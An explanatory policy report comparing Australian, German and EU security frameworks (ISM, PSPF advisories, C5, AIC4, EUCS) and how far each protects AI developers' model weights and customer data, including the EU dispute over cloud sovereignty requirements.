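The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (September 2026), a chapter of the ISM, has 19 controls in its section on developing AI applications and models. About half date from December 2025. All 19 apply at every level, from non-classified systems to TOP SECRET. The table shows those that concern the model itself or its training data.

| Control | Last changed | Requirement | Effect on model weights |
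|---|---|---|---|
| ISM-2086 | December 2025 | "The source and integrity of AI models, structures and weights are verified." | Reveals altered or substituted weights |
| ISM-2087 | December 2025 | "The source and integrity of training data for AI models is verified." | Makes it harder to corrupt a model during training |
| ISM-2072 | December 2025 | Developers store models in a "non-executable file format" | Stops a model file from running hidden code on the machine that loads it |
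| ISM-2085 | June 2026 | The service does not reveal a model's exact confidence scores | Withholds information that helps someone imitate the model |
| ISM-2090 | December 2025 | "Rate limiting is applied to inference queries for AI models." | Slows down imitation by mass querying |
| ISM-2103 | March 2026 | No training on an organisation's data without "informed and explicit consent" | Keeps customer data out of the weights unless its owner agrees |

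ISM-2086 is the only one of these controls that mentions weights, and it concerns tampering. A developer could comply by calculating a digital fingerprint of the weights when training ends and comparing it with the fingerprint of the copy on each inference machine. This check would detect changes to the weights, but it wouldn't detect that someone had copied them, because copying a file doesn't change its fingerprint.

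ISM-2085 and ISM-2090 give the developer's intellectual property some protection. The Directorate warns that attackers may "steal intellectual property by cloning an AI model's behaviour", as in distillation, and recommends limiting queries as one response. The controls may slow down a rival that tries to copy the model through the chatbot's public interface, but a thief with access to the server's storage wouldn't need to query the model to steal its weights.

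The Australian Signals Directorate's *March 2026 changes* (2026) added a control and a general principle on AI, besides the consent rule. The control bars staff who use their own phones or computers to reach OFFICIAL: Sensitive or PROTECTED systems from giving unapproved AI agents access to them. The principle, GOV-08, makes an organisation's board or executive committee accountable for ensuring that AI is "secure, controllable, human-supervised" and used ethically. A developer that adopted the whole ISM could hardly call its AI secure if anyone could steal the model. But GOV-08 prescribes no particular safeguard, so an assessor would have to look elsewhere for one to test.

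Other additions deal mainly with the use of AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025) added a control recommending that organisations write a policy on general-purpose AI. The June 2026 edition recommended using AI models to help test software for flaws, which IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes as part of a shift towards treating AI as a defensive tool. In September 2026 the Directorate added advice on AI agents, which are programs that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. It recommended that each agent have its own identity and an entry in a register that lists the tools and data it can reach, and that people approve its high-impact actions. A developer that lets agents work on its research systems would be safer if it followed this advice, because an agent with broad permissions could reach stored weights.

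The nearest thing to a rule against stealing weights is an older, general software control, ISM-1422. It requires developers to prevent unauthorised access to the "authoritative source for software", the controlled store from which they build their products. The AI section extends the general software controls to AI models, and the Directorate counts any file "consumed by the software development process" as a software artefact. The control would therefore protect finished weights kept in this store against copying as well as tampering. Checkpoints are usually kept in bulk storage instead, and a developer could argue that the control doesn't cover them because they are by-products of research that no released product uses.

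### Whether an assessment reaches the training systems

The ISM's AI section covers model development as well as applications, so it is relevant to companies that train models. But an IRAP assessor examines training systems only if they fall inside the assessment boundary, and the IRAP policy does not require a provider selling a chatbot to include its training cluster. An assessor could include the cluster if the chatbot's security depended on it, for example because new versions of the model pass directly from the cluster to the chatbot.

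The Directorate's older cloud guidance separates the assessment of a cloud provider from the assessment of its services, so that customers can check whether the company itself operates securely. An AI developer that sells its chatbot as a cloud service is a provider in this sense. A review of the company could examine how it screens staff, manages accounts and separates its networks, and these measures would also make it harder to steal weights from a research system. But the review is meant to tell customers whether they can trust the company with their data, so an assessor who found good staff screening would have no obvious reason to inspect old model checkpoints as well.

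Security requirements can also cover training systems that use customer data. Under the ISM, a developer may use data from its live service in a development system only if that system is at least as secure as the live one. If a department let the developer train a special version of the chatbot on its case files, the training machines would need to be at least as secure as the chatbot's live system. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' policy similarly covers its data when it is used for fine-tuning. In both countries, these protections don't apply when the training data is unrelated to the government.

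The ISM's advice to buyers follows the same pattern. Contracts should require providers to protect "any data entrusted to them", which covers a department's case files but not the developer's own weights. Another control is for agencies to choose suppliers with a strong record of keeping their own systems secure. A developer whose model had been stolen would presumably score badly on this, so the control gives developers some commercial reason to guard their weights. However, it doesn't specify how to guard them, and an undetected theft wouldn't affect a developer's record.

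### Generative AI and OFFICIAL information

Agencies have separate instructions for using ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools with routine information. The Department of Home Affairs published Policy Advisory 001-2025 on 7 October 2025, according to its *Protective Security Policy Advisories under the PSPF*. Six days later, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced companion guidance on public generative AI tools, meaning those anyone can use on the web.

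The permission covers only OFFICIAL information. Staff may put it into public tools if their agency's policy allows, as the Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* explains. They may not enter OFFICIAL: Sensitive or classified information. Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* adds that staff must keep out personal information and other people's copyright material. For sensitive or classified work, the government wants agencies to give priority to enterprise tools, which they can configure to meet their security requirements.

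The Department of Home Affairs' *Policy Advisory* says an agency may offer only products that are "hosted on Hosting Certification Framework providers, OpenAI or Anthropic", or that have been assessed for foreign ownership, control or influence. The Hosting Certification Framework is a scheme for companies that host government data, and the PSPF makes its use mandatory. According to Gliddon's *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* (2026), the framework sets controls for hosting infrastructure, supply chains and dependence on other technology. Home Affairs proposed stronger rules for the framework in April 2026.

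Home Affairs lists 16 certified providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and several Australian hosting companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. A separate PSPF direction requires agencies to carry out a foreign-ownership assessment before using a provider's products, but OpenAI and Anthropic are named as exceptions.

This concession exempts an agency only from checking whether a foreign state or company might control the provider. The agency must still put the tool through the PSPF's normal authorisation process and consider the Directorate's guidance. OpenAI's or Anthropic's presence on the list is not proof that anyone has approved the product's security.

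It is less clear what Home Affairs examined before it named the two companies. Its published summary refers to "the assurance given by the Department of Home Affairs" on foreign ownership but doesn't include the basis for that assurance. The technology news site iTnews reported in *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings* that the certified hosts had already passed high-level ownership checks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic received clearance only with the advisory itself. Home Affairs consulted the Directorate on the policy, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data*, so the government's security specialists had a chance to object. But neither the summary nor the press reports mention an inspection of either developer's systems. The exception is therefore evidence that the government accepted the two companies' ownership, but not evidence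 of how well they guard their weights.

For other developers, the wording about hosting may matter more. Read literally, it means a small company's chatbot qualifies if it runs on Amazon's cloud, even if nobody has examined the company that trained the model. Elsewhere the summary refers to products "certified under" the framework, which might be a stricter test, though on either reading the certificate belongs to the host.

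The advisory also seems to conflict with the rule on IRAP assessments. Cybernion reads the PSPF as requiring an assessment of outsourced cloud services even for OFFICIAL information, yet Home Affairs doesn't list one among its conditions for generative AI. The ISM may explain the gap, because it says an AI service can be a managed service, a cloud service, both or neither, depending on how an organisation deploys it and who manages it. An agency might argue that a public website its staff occasionally visit is not an outsourced service, but that would be hard to argue for a paid chatbot that handles the agency's files every day.

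Agencies have also set their own limits. The Department of Finance lets staff use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only with unofficial and non-sensitive OFFICIAL information, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. Home Affairs issued another advisory in 2026, on the most advanced AI models, but iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes it as advice on defending agencies against faster attacks. In late 2025 Home Affairs was also discussing with suppliers how agencies might use generative AI with PROTECTED information. Under the existing rules, a cloud-based AI service handling PROTECTED information would need an IRAP assessment, and the developer would have to decide with its assessor how much of its own business to include in the assessment boundary.

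## Germany: the C5 catalogue

A C5 report, unlike an Australian IRAP report, contains an auditor's opinion on whether the provider met the criteria. BSI published the first edition of the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue in 2016 and revised it in 2020 and 2026. In the foreword to BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), the agency's president explained that BSI leaves the inspections to public accountants because most cloud services operate globally and a national authority would struggle to audit them alone. BSI therefore sets security goals, lets providers choose how to reach them, and relies on accountants, who already audit companies' internal controls.

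### From the system description to the opinion

Suppose the developer of the case-file chatbot wants to sell it to a German ministry. The developer first writes a system description covering the service, the components that deliver it, the controls for developing and operating it, and the C5 criteria that apply. The description must also state which country's courts have jurisdiction over the developer and where it processes and stores customer data. The developer's management then declares in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria.

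The auditor tests this declaration. C5:2020 groups its criteria into 17 areas, ranging from staff and physical security to handling investigators' requests for data. The developer can keep its existing controls without copying the wording of the criteria into its own rules, and the auditor judges whether those controls reach the level that BSI describes. If the developer considers a criterion irrelevant to its service, it must explain why, and the auditor decides whether the explanation is valid.

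BSI expects "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000, the international standard that governs these audits. Auditors can also carry out a direct examination, in which they gather the facts themselves from interviews and documents. BSI recommends this for providers that have not yet documented their controls well enough to write a system description.

Like an IRAP assessor, the auditor works for the provider and so faces the same commercial pressure. Germany relies on the accountancy profession's independence rules to contain that pressure. BSI also wants the senior members of the audit team to have three years' experience of IT audits or a recognised qualification. But BSI takes no part in the audit or reporting, whereas the Australian Signals Directorate supervises IRAP assessors. A weak C5 report is therefore more likely to go unnoticed unless a customer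 reads it carefully.

### Type 1 and Type 2, basic and additional criteria

A Type 1 report covers controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period. Suppose the developer has a rule that departing engineers lose their access on their last day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor might read the procedure and check that someone has set it up. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might take a sample of engineers who left during the year and compare their last days with the dates their accounts closed.

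BSI considers only a Type 2 audit sufficient for judging whether a provider's controls meet the criteria. It accepts a Type 1 audit for a service's first examination but does not accept several in a row. centron's Type 1 attestation from June 2026 is therefore a reasonable first step, but a buyer should expect a Type 2 report to follow.

Even a Type 2 report covers only a past period. The software company SAP offers customers and prospective customers a report on its Customer Experience products that covers 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. A ministry that read it in December 2026 would have no audited evidence about the previous eight months. BSI advises customers to keep asking for new reports after signing the contract.

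C5 has basic and additional criteria. The basic criteria are the minimum for information with a normal need for protection, and every C5 audit covers them. The additional criteria are for customers with more sensitive information, and providers can choose whether to include them. One service with an unqualified opinion may therefore have passed a stricter audit than another, and the ministry has to decide whether the basic criteria are enough for its case files.

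### Exceptions, subcontractors and the customer's duties

A C5 report includes the auditor's opinion, management's declaration, the system description, and a list of criteria, controls, tests and results. If the auditor discovers that three former engineers kept their accounts for a week after leaving, the report has to record this in the list as a deviation. The auditor then asks what caused it and whether another control made up for it, such as a hardware key that the engineers had already handed back. If so, the auditor may still give an unqualified opinion, and a buyer who reads only that opinion would not learn of the deviation.

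The provider must also state when it will fix the problem and whether an earlier report mentioned it. The audit does not cover this information, so the repair date is only a promise from the provider.

A report may also cover less of a subcontractor's work than the buyer expects. The chatbot runs on rented machines, so the cloud company that owns them will normally count as a subcontractor for physical security and much of the daily operation. The developer can either have the auditor examine the cloud company's controls too (the "inclusive" method) or only describe what the cloud company does and how the developer monitors that work (the "carve-out" method). A ministry that receives a carve-out report also needs the cloud company's own C5 report, and the system description has to state whether one is available.

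The report also lists the customer's duties. BSI introduced "corresponding criteria" in 2020 to help providers write this list. The chatbot's developer would probably include managing the ministry's user accounts among the ministry's duties. If the ministry neglects this, the auditor's opinion gives it little assurance, because the auditor assumed that the customer would perform the listed duties.

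### Where German law requires C5

C5 is voluntary by default. The main exception is health care, where section 393 of the Social Code Book V has applied since 1 July 2024. According to a translation by the law firm SMP, it lets health-care providers, statutory health and long-term care insurers, and the companies that process data for them use cloud services for health and social data if they meet its conditions, which include a current C5 attestation. A Type 1 attestation was enough at first, but the law has required Type 2 since 1 July 2025, according to Rödl's *BSI C5* (2025).

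The federal health ministry, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, justified the stricter rules by citing the greater cyber risk since Russia's attack on Ukraine and the special sensitivity of health data. It was concerned with patients and the resilience of hospitals' systems, and did not cite providers' intellectual property as a reason.

If a hospital wanted the chatbot to summarise patient records, the developer would in practice need a C5 attestation because of section 393. The attestation would have to cover the cloud service that processes the records. It would have to cover the developer's research cluster only if the developer trained a model there on patient data.

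Section 393 does not cover all health care. Inside Privacy's *Germany enacts stricter requirements for the processing of health data* notes that the statutory health insurance system covers around 90% of the population. BVMed's *C5-Testat / § 393 SGB V Cloud-Einsatz im Gesundheitswesen* (2026), an information sheet from the medical technology industry's association, says that section 393 does not apply to treatment that a hospital bills to a private insurer or directly to a patient. The section also applies only to software that meets the legal definition of a cloud service, which requires on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A hospital that ran a model on its own servers would probably fall outside it.

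In June 2026 the association of private clinics, BDPK (2026), complained that supervisory authorities and companies interpret section 393 very differently, and asked parliament to clarify it.

Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Verordnung über gleichwertige Sicherheitsnachweise zum C5-Standard für Cloud-Computing-Dienste im Gesundheitswesen* (2025) temporarily lets providers that were not ready for the C5 requirement in time rely on an attestation or certificate under another standard. As alternatives, the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, lists the general security standard ISO/IEC 27001, BSI's own version of it, and the Cloud Controls Matrix, an industry catalogue. The provider must also document where its controls fall short of C5 and plan to close the gaps within 12 months. It needs a Type 1 attestation within 18 months and a Type 2 attestation within 24.

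Outside health care, customers and supervisors often expect C5 even where no comparable statute requires it. heise online reports that C5 is often considered decisive in banking, for digital passport photos and for government agencies. KPMG adds operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport companies. Rödl sees growing demand from private companies in other industries, although the legal duty covers only patient data.

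Public bodies have separate instructions on outside cloud services. One BSI document, which the transparency platform FragDenStaat has published, requires them to make sure they can enforce their claims against a provider and to allow for delays if they have to sue in another country. It cites C5 on the treatment of subcontractors. Such instructions give a ministry good reason to ask for a C5 report, but they are addressed to the ministry, so an AI developer has to respond only if it wants the contract.

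### What C5:2026 changed

The 2026 edition has 168 criteria, up from 121 in the 2020 edition, but still has 17 areas. Much of the new material comes from the "substantial" level of EUCS, the draft EU cloud certification scheme. Digital Policy Alert notes that ENISA had derived that level from C5:2020, so BSI was partly readopting a revised version of its own work. C5:2026 is also the security baseline for C3A, BSI's separate catalogue of sovereignty criteria.

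The table combines the changes that KPMG and Digital Policy Alert describe with the more technical summary in *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026), by the German security consultancy KolTEQ. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Confidential computing processes data inside a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read.

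| Topic | What the 2026 edition adds |
|---|---|
| Structure | Sub-criteria, and a distinction between additional criteria that tighten a basic requirement and those that cover something new |
| Key management | 14 controls, where KPMG counts two in the 2020 edition |
| Containers | An inventory, signed and hardened images, limited access to the host machines, and monitoring for unexpected data flows |
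| Confidential computing | Documentation of the technology and safeguards that keep the provider away from customer data and keys |
| Post-quantum cryptography | A plan for moving to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, an inventory of current methods and a yearly risk review |
| Supply chain | Checks on service companies before hiring them and at least once a year, a directory of them, and lists of software components |
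| Home working | Measures against the risks of staff working remotely |

Some of these changes matter more for the ministry's files than for model weights. For example, the yearly review of cryptography must cover the risk that attackers record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. Case files about named people may still be sensitive by then, whereas weights lose much of their commercial value once better models appear.

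The container criteria are more useful to a developer. Many companies run their inference software in containers, and restricting access to the host machine protects whatever is on it. Monitoring for unexpected data flows should also reveal a transfer of several hundred gigabytes from an inference server to an unknown address. In KolTEQ's summary, neither measure applies only to customer data.

C5:2026 may have less on AI than some auditors expected. In December 2025, Rödl predicted from BSI's publications that the new edition would include requirements for using AI. KPMG, KolTEQ and Digital Policy Alert do not mention AI among the main changes in the final version.

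Providers may already use the new edition, but accounts differ on what the deadline of 1 June 2027 applies to. KPMG refers to assessment periods, and Digital Policy Alert to audit engagements that begin on or after that date. The difference could matter to a company like SAP, whose audits cover April to March. It could use the 2020 edition for the year to March 2028 if the rule applies to periods that start after the deadline, but might have to use the new one if the start of the auditor's engagement counts. BSI avoided this problem in 2020 by making that year's edition binding for periods that ended on or after a fixed date.

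The larger catalogue will also mean more work. According to heise online, audits are already expensive, which makes them easier for established companies to afford, and the new edition does not solve this. A small AI company that wants to sell to hospitals still has to pay for one.

### Whose assets the criteria protect

The definitions in C5:2020 largely rule out coverage of a developer's own weights. BSI defines information security as the protection of customers' information that the cloud service processes, stores or transmits. The definition of "protection need" also refers only to customers' information. Even if a developer considered its weights its most valuable asset, that would not oblige it to meet any of the additional criteria.

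**Asset management** appears not to cover weights, although they are assets in the ordinary sense. This area aims to identify "the organisation's own assets" and protect them appropriately throughout their life, which for weights would begin in training. But BSI uses "assets" as a synonym for "system components", which it defines as the objects that the provider needs for the information security of the cloud service. Its examples are firewalls, load balancers, and web, application and database servers.

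The copy of the weights on an inference server arguably meets this definition, because it processes the ministry's text and someone who altered it could corrupt the summaries. Even if the copy doesn't, the application server it sits on clearly does. A checkpoint in the developer's research storage does not meet it, because the chatbot would be just as secure for its customers if the checkpoint did not exist. Likewise, laptops count only if the provider has concluded that losing one could endanger the security of the service.

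**Key management** is worded more broadly. The stated aim in the 2020 edition is the appropriate use of cryptography to protect the confidentiality, authenticity or integrity of "information", without specifying whose. On its own, this wording could include weights, and a developer with a good key management system could easily use it for checkpoints too. But the auditor applies the criteria to judge the security of the cloud service, which by definition means the security of customers' information. An auditor who found unencrypted checkpoints on a separate research system would have little basis for recording a deviation.

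The key management controls added in 2026 don't obviously change this. They should make it harder to steal the keys that a service uses, including any that protect the weights on its servers. But they help protect stored checkpoints only if the developer encrypts those checkpoints under the same system.

**Privileged access** controls protect the weights most directly. They aim to prevent unauthorised access by controlling how the provider's own users, who usually have privileged rights, identify themselves and what they may do. BSI does not limit these controls to customer data, so restricting who can administer the inference servers protects the weights there as well as the ministry's files, as with the UK's principle 12. A researcher who works only on unreleased models has no privileged access to the chatbot, so the auditor would normally have no reason to examine their account.

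The **confidential computing** criteria protect different things depending on who the customer is. KolTEQ summarises criteria OPS-32 and OPS-33 of the 2026 edition as requiring safeguards that stop the provider, or anyone unauthorised, from accessing customer data and keys. When the developer sells the chatbot, the ministry is the customer, and these safeguards would stop the developer's staff from accessing the case files. When the developer is the customer of a cloud company, the same safeguards would help stop that company from accessing the weights.

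This also applies to other parts of the catalogue. OPS-24 in the 2020 edition requires providers to keep different customers' data strictly separate on shared machines, according to the paraphrase in *C5 (Germany) OPS-24* on The Art of Service, a compliance reference site. If a developer trains its models on a cloud service with a C5 attestation, an auditor has checked that other tenants cannot easily reach its weights. The developer gets this protection by buying the service, and can give it up by choosing a cheaper cloud without an attestation or building its own data centre.

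The rules on disclosing incidents also focus on the customer's interests. In a Type 2 report, the provider must describe significant incidents in which the service missed its promised availability, outsiders gained access to customers' data, or the integrity of stored data was compromised. A thief who copied only the chatbot's weights would cause none of these. An auditor who learned of the theft might well record a deviation if it revealed a failed control on the inference servers. But a theft from the research cluster might not affect the report at all, even if the thief copied the developer's most important model.

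C5 covers some development work. The system description must include the provider's controls for developing the service as well as running it, and one of the 17 areas covers security in the development of system components. A developer that treats model training as part of developing its chatbot might therefore include the training cluster. However, the area's stated aim is to secure the service's components, so an auditor would look mainly for ways someone could tamper with the model before release. Controls against tampering often make copying harder too, since both begin with unauthorised access, but they would apply only to models intended for the service.

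### AIC4, the catalogue for AI cloud services

BSI published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* in 2021 to fill some of C5's gaps on AI. It sets a baseline for cloud services that use machine learning, with criteria on security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. A provider keeps its C5 controls and adds those in AIC4, and BSI advises customers to ask for reports on both.

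AIC4 covers development, testing and validation as well as operation, so an auditor who applies it to the chatbot has a clear reason to look at how the developer trained the model. C5 alone gives only an indirect reason to do so.

Two criteria come close to covering the protection of weights. *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, BSI's guide to AIC4, explains that criterion SR-02 requires providers to include AI-specific attacks in their risk management and take appropriate safeguards. The guide mentions attacks that extract data from a model, such as a series of questions that gets a chatbot to reveal a patient's details from its training data. Distillation is also an AI-specific attack, so a thorough risk assessment should cover it, but the guide does not mention it. The guide also does not mention the theft of weights from storage, which needs no AI-specific technique. Such theft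 would fall under C5, which AIC4 supplements.

The other relevant criterion, DM-02, requires access management for training and input data to prevent security breaches involving that data inside an organisation. A training cluster has to read training data, so DM-02 should restrict who can reach the cluster, or at least the storage attached to it. This would give some incidental protection to the weights the cluster produces. DM-02 no longer protects a checkpoint once the developer moves it to a system without training data.

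AIC4 is also dated. BSI wrote it for techniques such as random forests and deep neural networks, applied to tasks like image classification and language processing. BSI did not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, though developers now depend on this technique to train their leading models. BSI acknowledges that auditors would have to adapt some of the criteria for reinforcement learning.

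It is hard to tell how many providers have used AIC4. Auditors do not report their AIC4 work to BSI or send it their reports, so BSI has no basis for a count. For C5, BSI's *Cloud computing C5 criteria catalogue*, an older web page, gave a figure of more than a dozen attestations. Specialists know AIC4, but this is not evidence that many providers have paid for an audit. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, described it as a well-known resource, and KPMG promotes it to cloud providers as a way to demonstrate security and good governance under the EU's AI Act.

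BSI has decided not to update AIC4, because international work on testing AI is still changing quickly. The catalogue remains available for voluntary use, but services cannot be certified against it. In 2025 BSI published newer AI catalogues for public administration and the financial sector. According to *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, by the German security consultancy usd, the financial catalogue translates the AI Act into tests for banks and similar companies, including tests of robustness, data quality and IT security. It is written for organisations that use AI in their business, most of which do not train the large models they rely on.

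The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body that develops cloud security standards, addresses the problem more explicitly than BSI does. Its AI controls have a separate area for model security, which includes unauthorised access to models and the protection of weights. The Alliance compared all 247 of these controls with AIC4 and found no gap for 210 of them. That total does not show whether the controls on weights are among the other 37.

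## The EU cloud certification scheme and the dispute over sovereignty requirements

Much of what BSI added to C5 in 2026 came from EUCS, a cloud certification scheme that the EU has not finished. On 9 December 2019, the European Commission asked ENISA to draft it. The Commission wanted a single certificate that every member state would recognise, so that providers would no longer need separate assessments for Germany, France and other countries. ENISA published a first draft about a year later. Since then, governments have argued over sovereignty requirements, which are conditions on where a provider is established, who controls it and which country's law can compel it.

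### How the EU makes a certification scheme

Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, a scheme goes through four steps:

1. Request: the Commission asks ENISA to draft a scheme, usually one from a published work programme.
2. Draft: ENISA writes a "candidate scheme" with outside experts. For EUCS, it chose 20 people from cloud providers, their customers and assessment bodies. About 12 more came from accreditation bodies and member states.
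3. Opinion: the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which represents national authorities, gives an opinion on the draft. ENISA must take it into account but does not have to follow it.
4. Adoption: the Commission turns the draft into law through an implementing act, on which the European Parliament does not vote.

Member states have the most power at the last step of adopting a scheme. The Commission cannot adopt one until a committee of their representatives has given an opinion, as Eckhardt and Hoffmann explain in *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (2025), a study for the German think tank cep. If the committee rejects the draft, the Commission has to amend it or go to an appeal committee, and a second rejection is final. The Commission therefore had little reason to force a vote on EUCS while governments disagreed.

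EU certification is voluntary unless EU or national law makes it compulsory, which is a realistic prospect for cloud services. The NIS 2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for important sectors, lets member states require organisations such as energy companies, banks, hospitals and public administrations to use certified services. Under certain conditions, the Commission can impose the same duty across the EU. Public bodies can also ask for a certificate when they award contracts. A provider that could not obtain the highest EUCS level might therefore lose customers who would not otherwise have required it.

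EUCS would also replace national schemes for the same services, which would cease to have effect on a date the Commission sets when it adopts EUCS. Existing national certificates would stay valid until they expire, but member states could not create new schemes that conflict with EUCS, except on national security grounds.

This rule helps explain why France cared so much about the contents of EUCS. France's scheme, SecNumCloud, excludes providers under foreign control, and an EU scheme without that condition could have replaced it. The effect on Germany is less certain. ENISA treats C5 as a national scheme, but Germany might argue that C5 is not a certification scheme because it produces an auditor's report rather than a certificate. If C5 did lapse, Germany would probably have to amend the health-care law that requires it.

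### The three levels

The table follows ENISA's *EUCS* (2023), the draft of May 2023. A certificate would last three years at every level.

| EUCS level | Suitable for | Attacker it should deter | How assessors check | Who issues the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Non-critical data, such as a public website | One person with limited skills who repeats a known attack | They mainly review documents from the provider's internal audit | An accredited assessment body |
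| Substantial | Business-critical data, such as email and customer records | A small team that knows many hacking techniques but has limited resources | They visit the site, interview staff, inspect samples and check that controls worked over a period, with limited penetration testing | An accredited assessment body |
| High | Mission-critical data and systems | A highly skilled team that can recruit insiders or buy unpublished vulnerabilities | They also carry out deeper penetration tests and check that the provider monitors essential controls automatically | The national cybersecurity certification authority, or a body it authorises |

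The Cybersecurity Act allows schemes to let providers assess themselves at the basic level, but ENISA chose not to permit this for cloud services. The substantial level resembles a Type 2 C5 audit, because both test whether controls worked over time. ENISA cautioned that even high-level certification cannot guarantee that a service will resist the most skilled and best-funded teams if they are determined to attack it.

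A provider can rely on another provider's certificate. If the cloud company that hosts the ministry's chatbot held an EUCS certificate, the AI developer would not have to pay for a second audit of the same data centre. The cloud company's certificate would have to be at least at the level the developer wanted, so a chatbot running on machines certified only as substantial could not be certified as high this way.

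Most of the technical controls no longer depend on the scheme's adoption. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC developed them in parallel and published them in 2024 as CEN/TS 18026, a technical specification that sorts cybersecurity requirements for cloud services into three levels. Under ENISA's 2023 draft, a reference to the specification could replace the controls in the scheme if the specification was ready in time, though some requirements that expressly mention the EU would have stayed in the scheme. Providers can already use the specification to prepare, but complying with it does not get them an EUCS certificate.

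### From disclosure to EU ownership and back

ENISA (2020) published its first draft on 22 December 2020. The draft required providers to disclose where they stored and processed customers' data and which law applied, so that customers could decide what to accept. According to Eckhardt and Hoffmann, ENISA stated expressly that the scheme should not restrict the data's location or the applicable law. A US company could have obtained a certificate at any level if its security was good enough.

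By February 2023, the Commission had asked ENISA to add "immunity (sovereignty) requirements" at the high level, according to ECIPE (2023), a think tank that favours open trade. ENISA added them in its May 2023 draft, which split the high level into two tiers, provisionally named CS-EL3 and CS-EL4. At every level, contracts had to be under the law of a member state and could not give jurisdiction to courts outside the EU. The other sovereignty requirements applied only to the two high tiers.

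| Subject | CS-EL3 | CS-EL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' requests for data | The contract states that the provider will consider only requests under EU or member-state law | The provider must also take technical and organisational measures to keep this promise |
| Location | The customer can choose an option in which all data and operations stay in the EU | Data and operations stay in the EU, except for listed support work and exceptional cases |
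| Staff and suppliers | Anyone who can reach customer data must be in the EU or work under the supervision of a vetted employee there | Same |
| Risk from foreign law | The provider assesses the risk and informs customers who ask | Same |
| Ownership | No restriction | The provider's registered head office and global headquarters are in the EU, and no company from outside the EU has effective control over it |

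ENISA borrowed its definition of effective control from EU merger law. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or indirectly, alone or with others. A US cloud company could not have met the condition by setting up a German subsidiary, because the American parent would still control it. However, the condition did not cover who wrote the provider's software, so an independent European company could have run American software under licence.

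ENISA had not settled who would investigate a provider's ownership. One passage of the sovereignty annex, Annex J, said that a government authority should decide, because assessment bodies usually lack the legal and financial expertise, and that these bodies should only check that the authority had approved the provider. A later passage gave the task to the assessment bodies that issue certificates at the high level.

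The plan met resistance in October 2023. Hartholt (2023) reported in *EU weert Amerikaanse cloud toch niet*, an article in the Dutch magazine Binnenlands Bestuur, that several member states had opposed it in the Council, where national governments meet. That month, the European Parliament's industry committee voted for a larger role for Parliament in certification schemes, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs agree to give European Parliament more power over European certification schemes*.

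ENISA's draft of March 2024 dropped the ownership and location requirements, merged the two high tiers and removed Annex J. It would still have required providers to use a member state's law in their contracts and disclose where they keep data. The argument continued in February 2025, when Sarah Knafo, a French member of the European Parliament from a far-right group, proposed in a draft report that EUCS follow the French scheme, according to Euronews (2025). Two months later, Eckhardt and Hoffmann wrote that officials were still privately discussing whether to restore the requirements, though this was thought unlikely.

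### The case for sovereignty requirements

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, runs SecNumCloud and assesses the technical security of cloud services under the scheme. Since 2022 it has also required providers to have their head office in the EU. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the company individually and 39% together. The scheme is based on the assumption that neither a contract nor a European data centre can fully protect data if the provider has to obey a foreign court.

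European governments worry most about the United States, whose CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. If the ministry's chatbot ran in Frankfurt on machines owned by a US company, a US court could order the company to produce the case files. The company would then have to break either US law or the promise it had made to its customers under CS-EL3 to consider only European requests. CS-EL4 was meant to give the ministry a provider much less likely to face this choice.

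Encryption is an alternative for stored files. If the ministry keeps the only key, a provider that receives an order can hand over only unreadable data. But the chatbot has to read a file to summarise it, so the text is normally unencrypted on the inference machine while the model is running. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, though the customer then has to trust the hardware manufacturer, which may also be American.

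A better objection is that European ownership does not guarantee immunity from foreign law. A European provider with an office or customers in the United States may also fall under US jurisdiction. ENISA's ownership requirement limited who could control a provider but did not prevent the provider from opening a US subsidiary. US authorities do have less leverage over a company that keeps its managers and most of its assets in Europe, so CS-EL4 would have reduced the risk from foreign law without removing it.

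Supporters also worry about dependence on foreign providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 65% of the EU cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited by Eckhardt and Hoffmann. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, warned in 2024 that the lack of equivalent European services exposes industry to disruption and makes it hard to change provider. A top tier reserved for European companies would have given them a market in which to grow, so they had a commercial interest in this argument. But a ministry could still lose its chatbot if a foreign government ordered the provider to suspend service, even if the provider had strong defences against hackers.

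### The case against

Opponents' most immediate concern was that the requirements would close the market to US companies. To qualify for CS-EL4, a US company would have had to move its global headquarters to Europe and no longer be controlled by companies outside the EU. European customers would have had fewer services to choose from and might have paid more for them. Supporters could reply that the restriction applied only to the most sensitive data and that CS-EL3 remained open to everyone.

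ENISA defined sensitive data broadly, which weakens that reply. Its examples included government deliberations and defence secrets, but also medical confidentiality, privacy and trade secrets. Almost every hospital and many manufacturers hold such data. If a government had used NIS 2 to require CS-EL4 for all of them, US providers would have lost a large part of the market.

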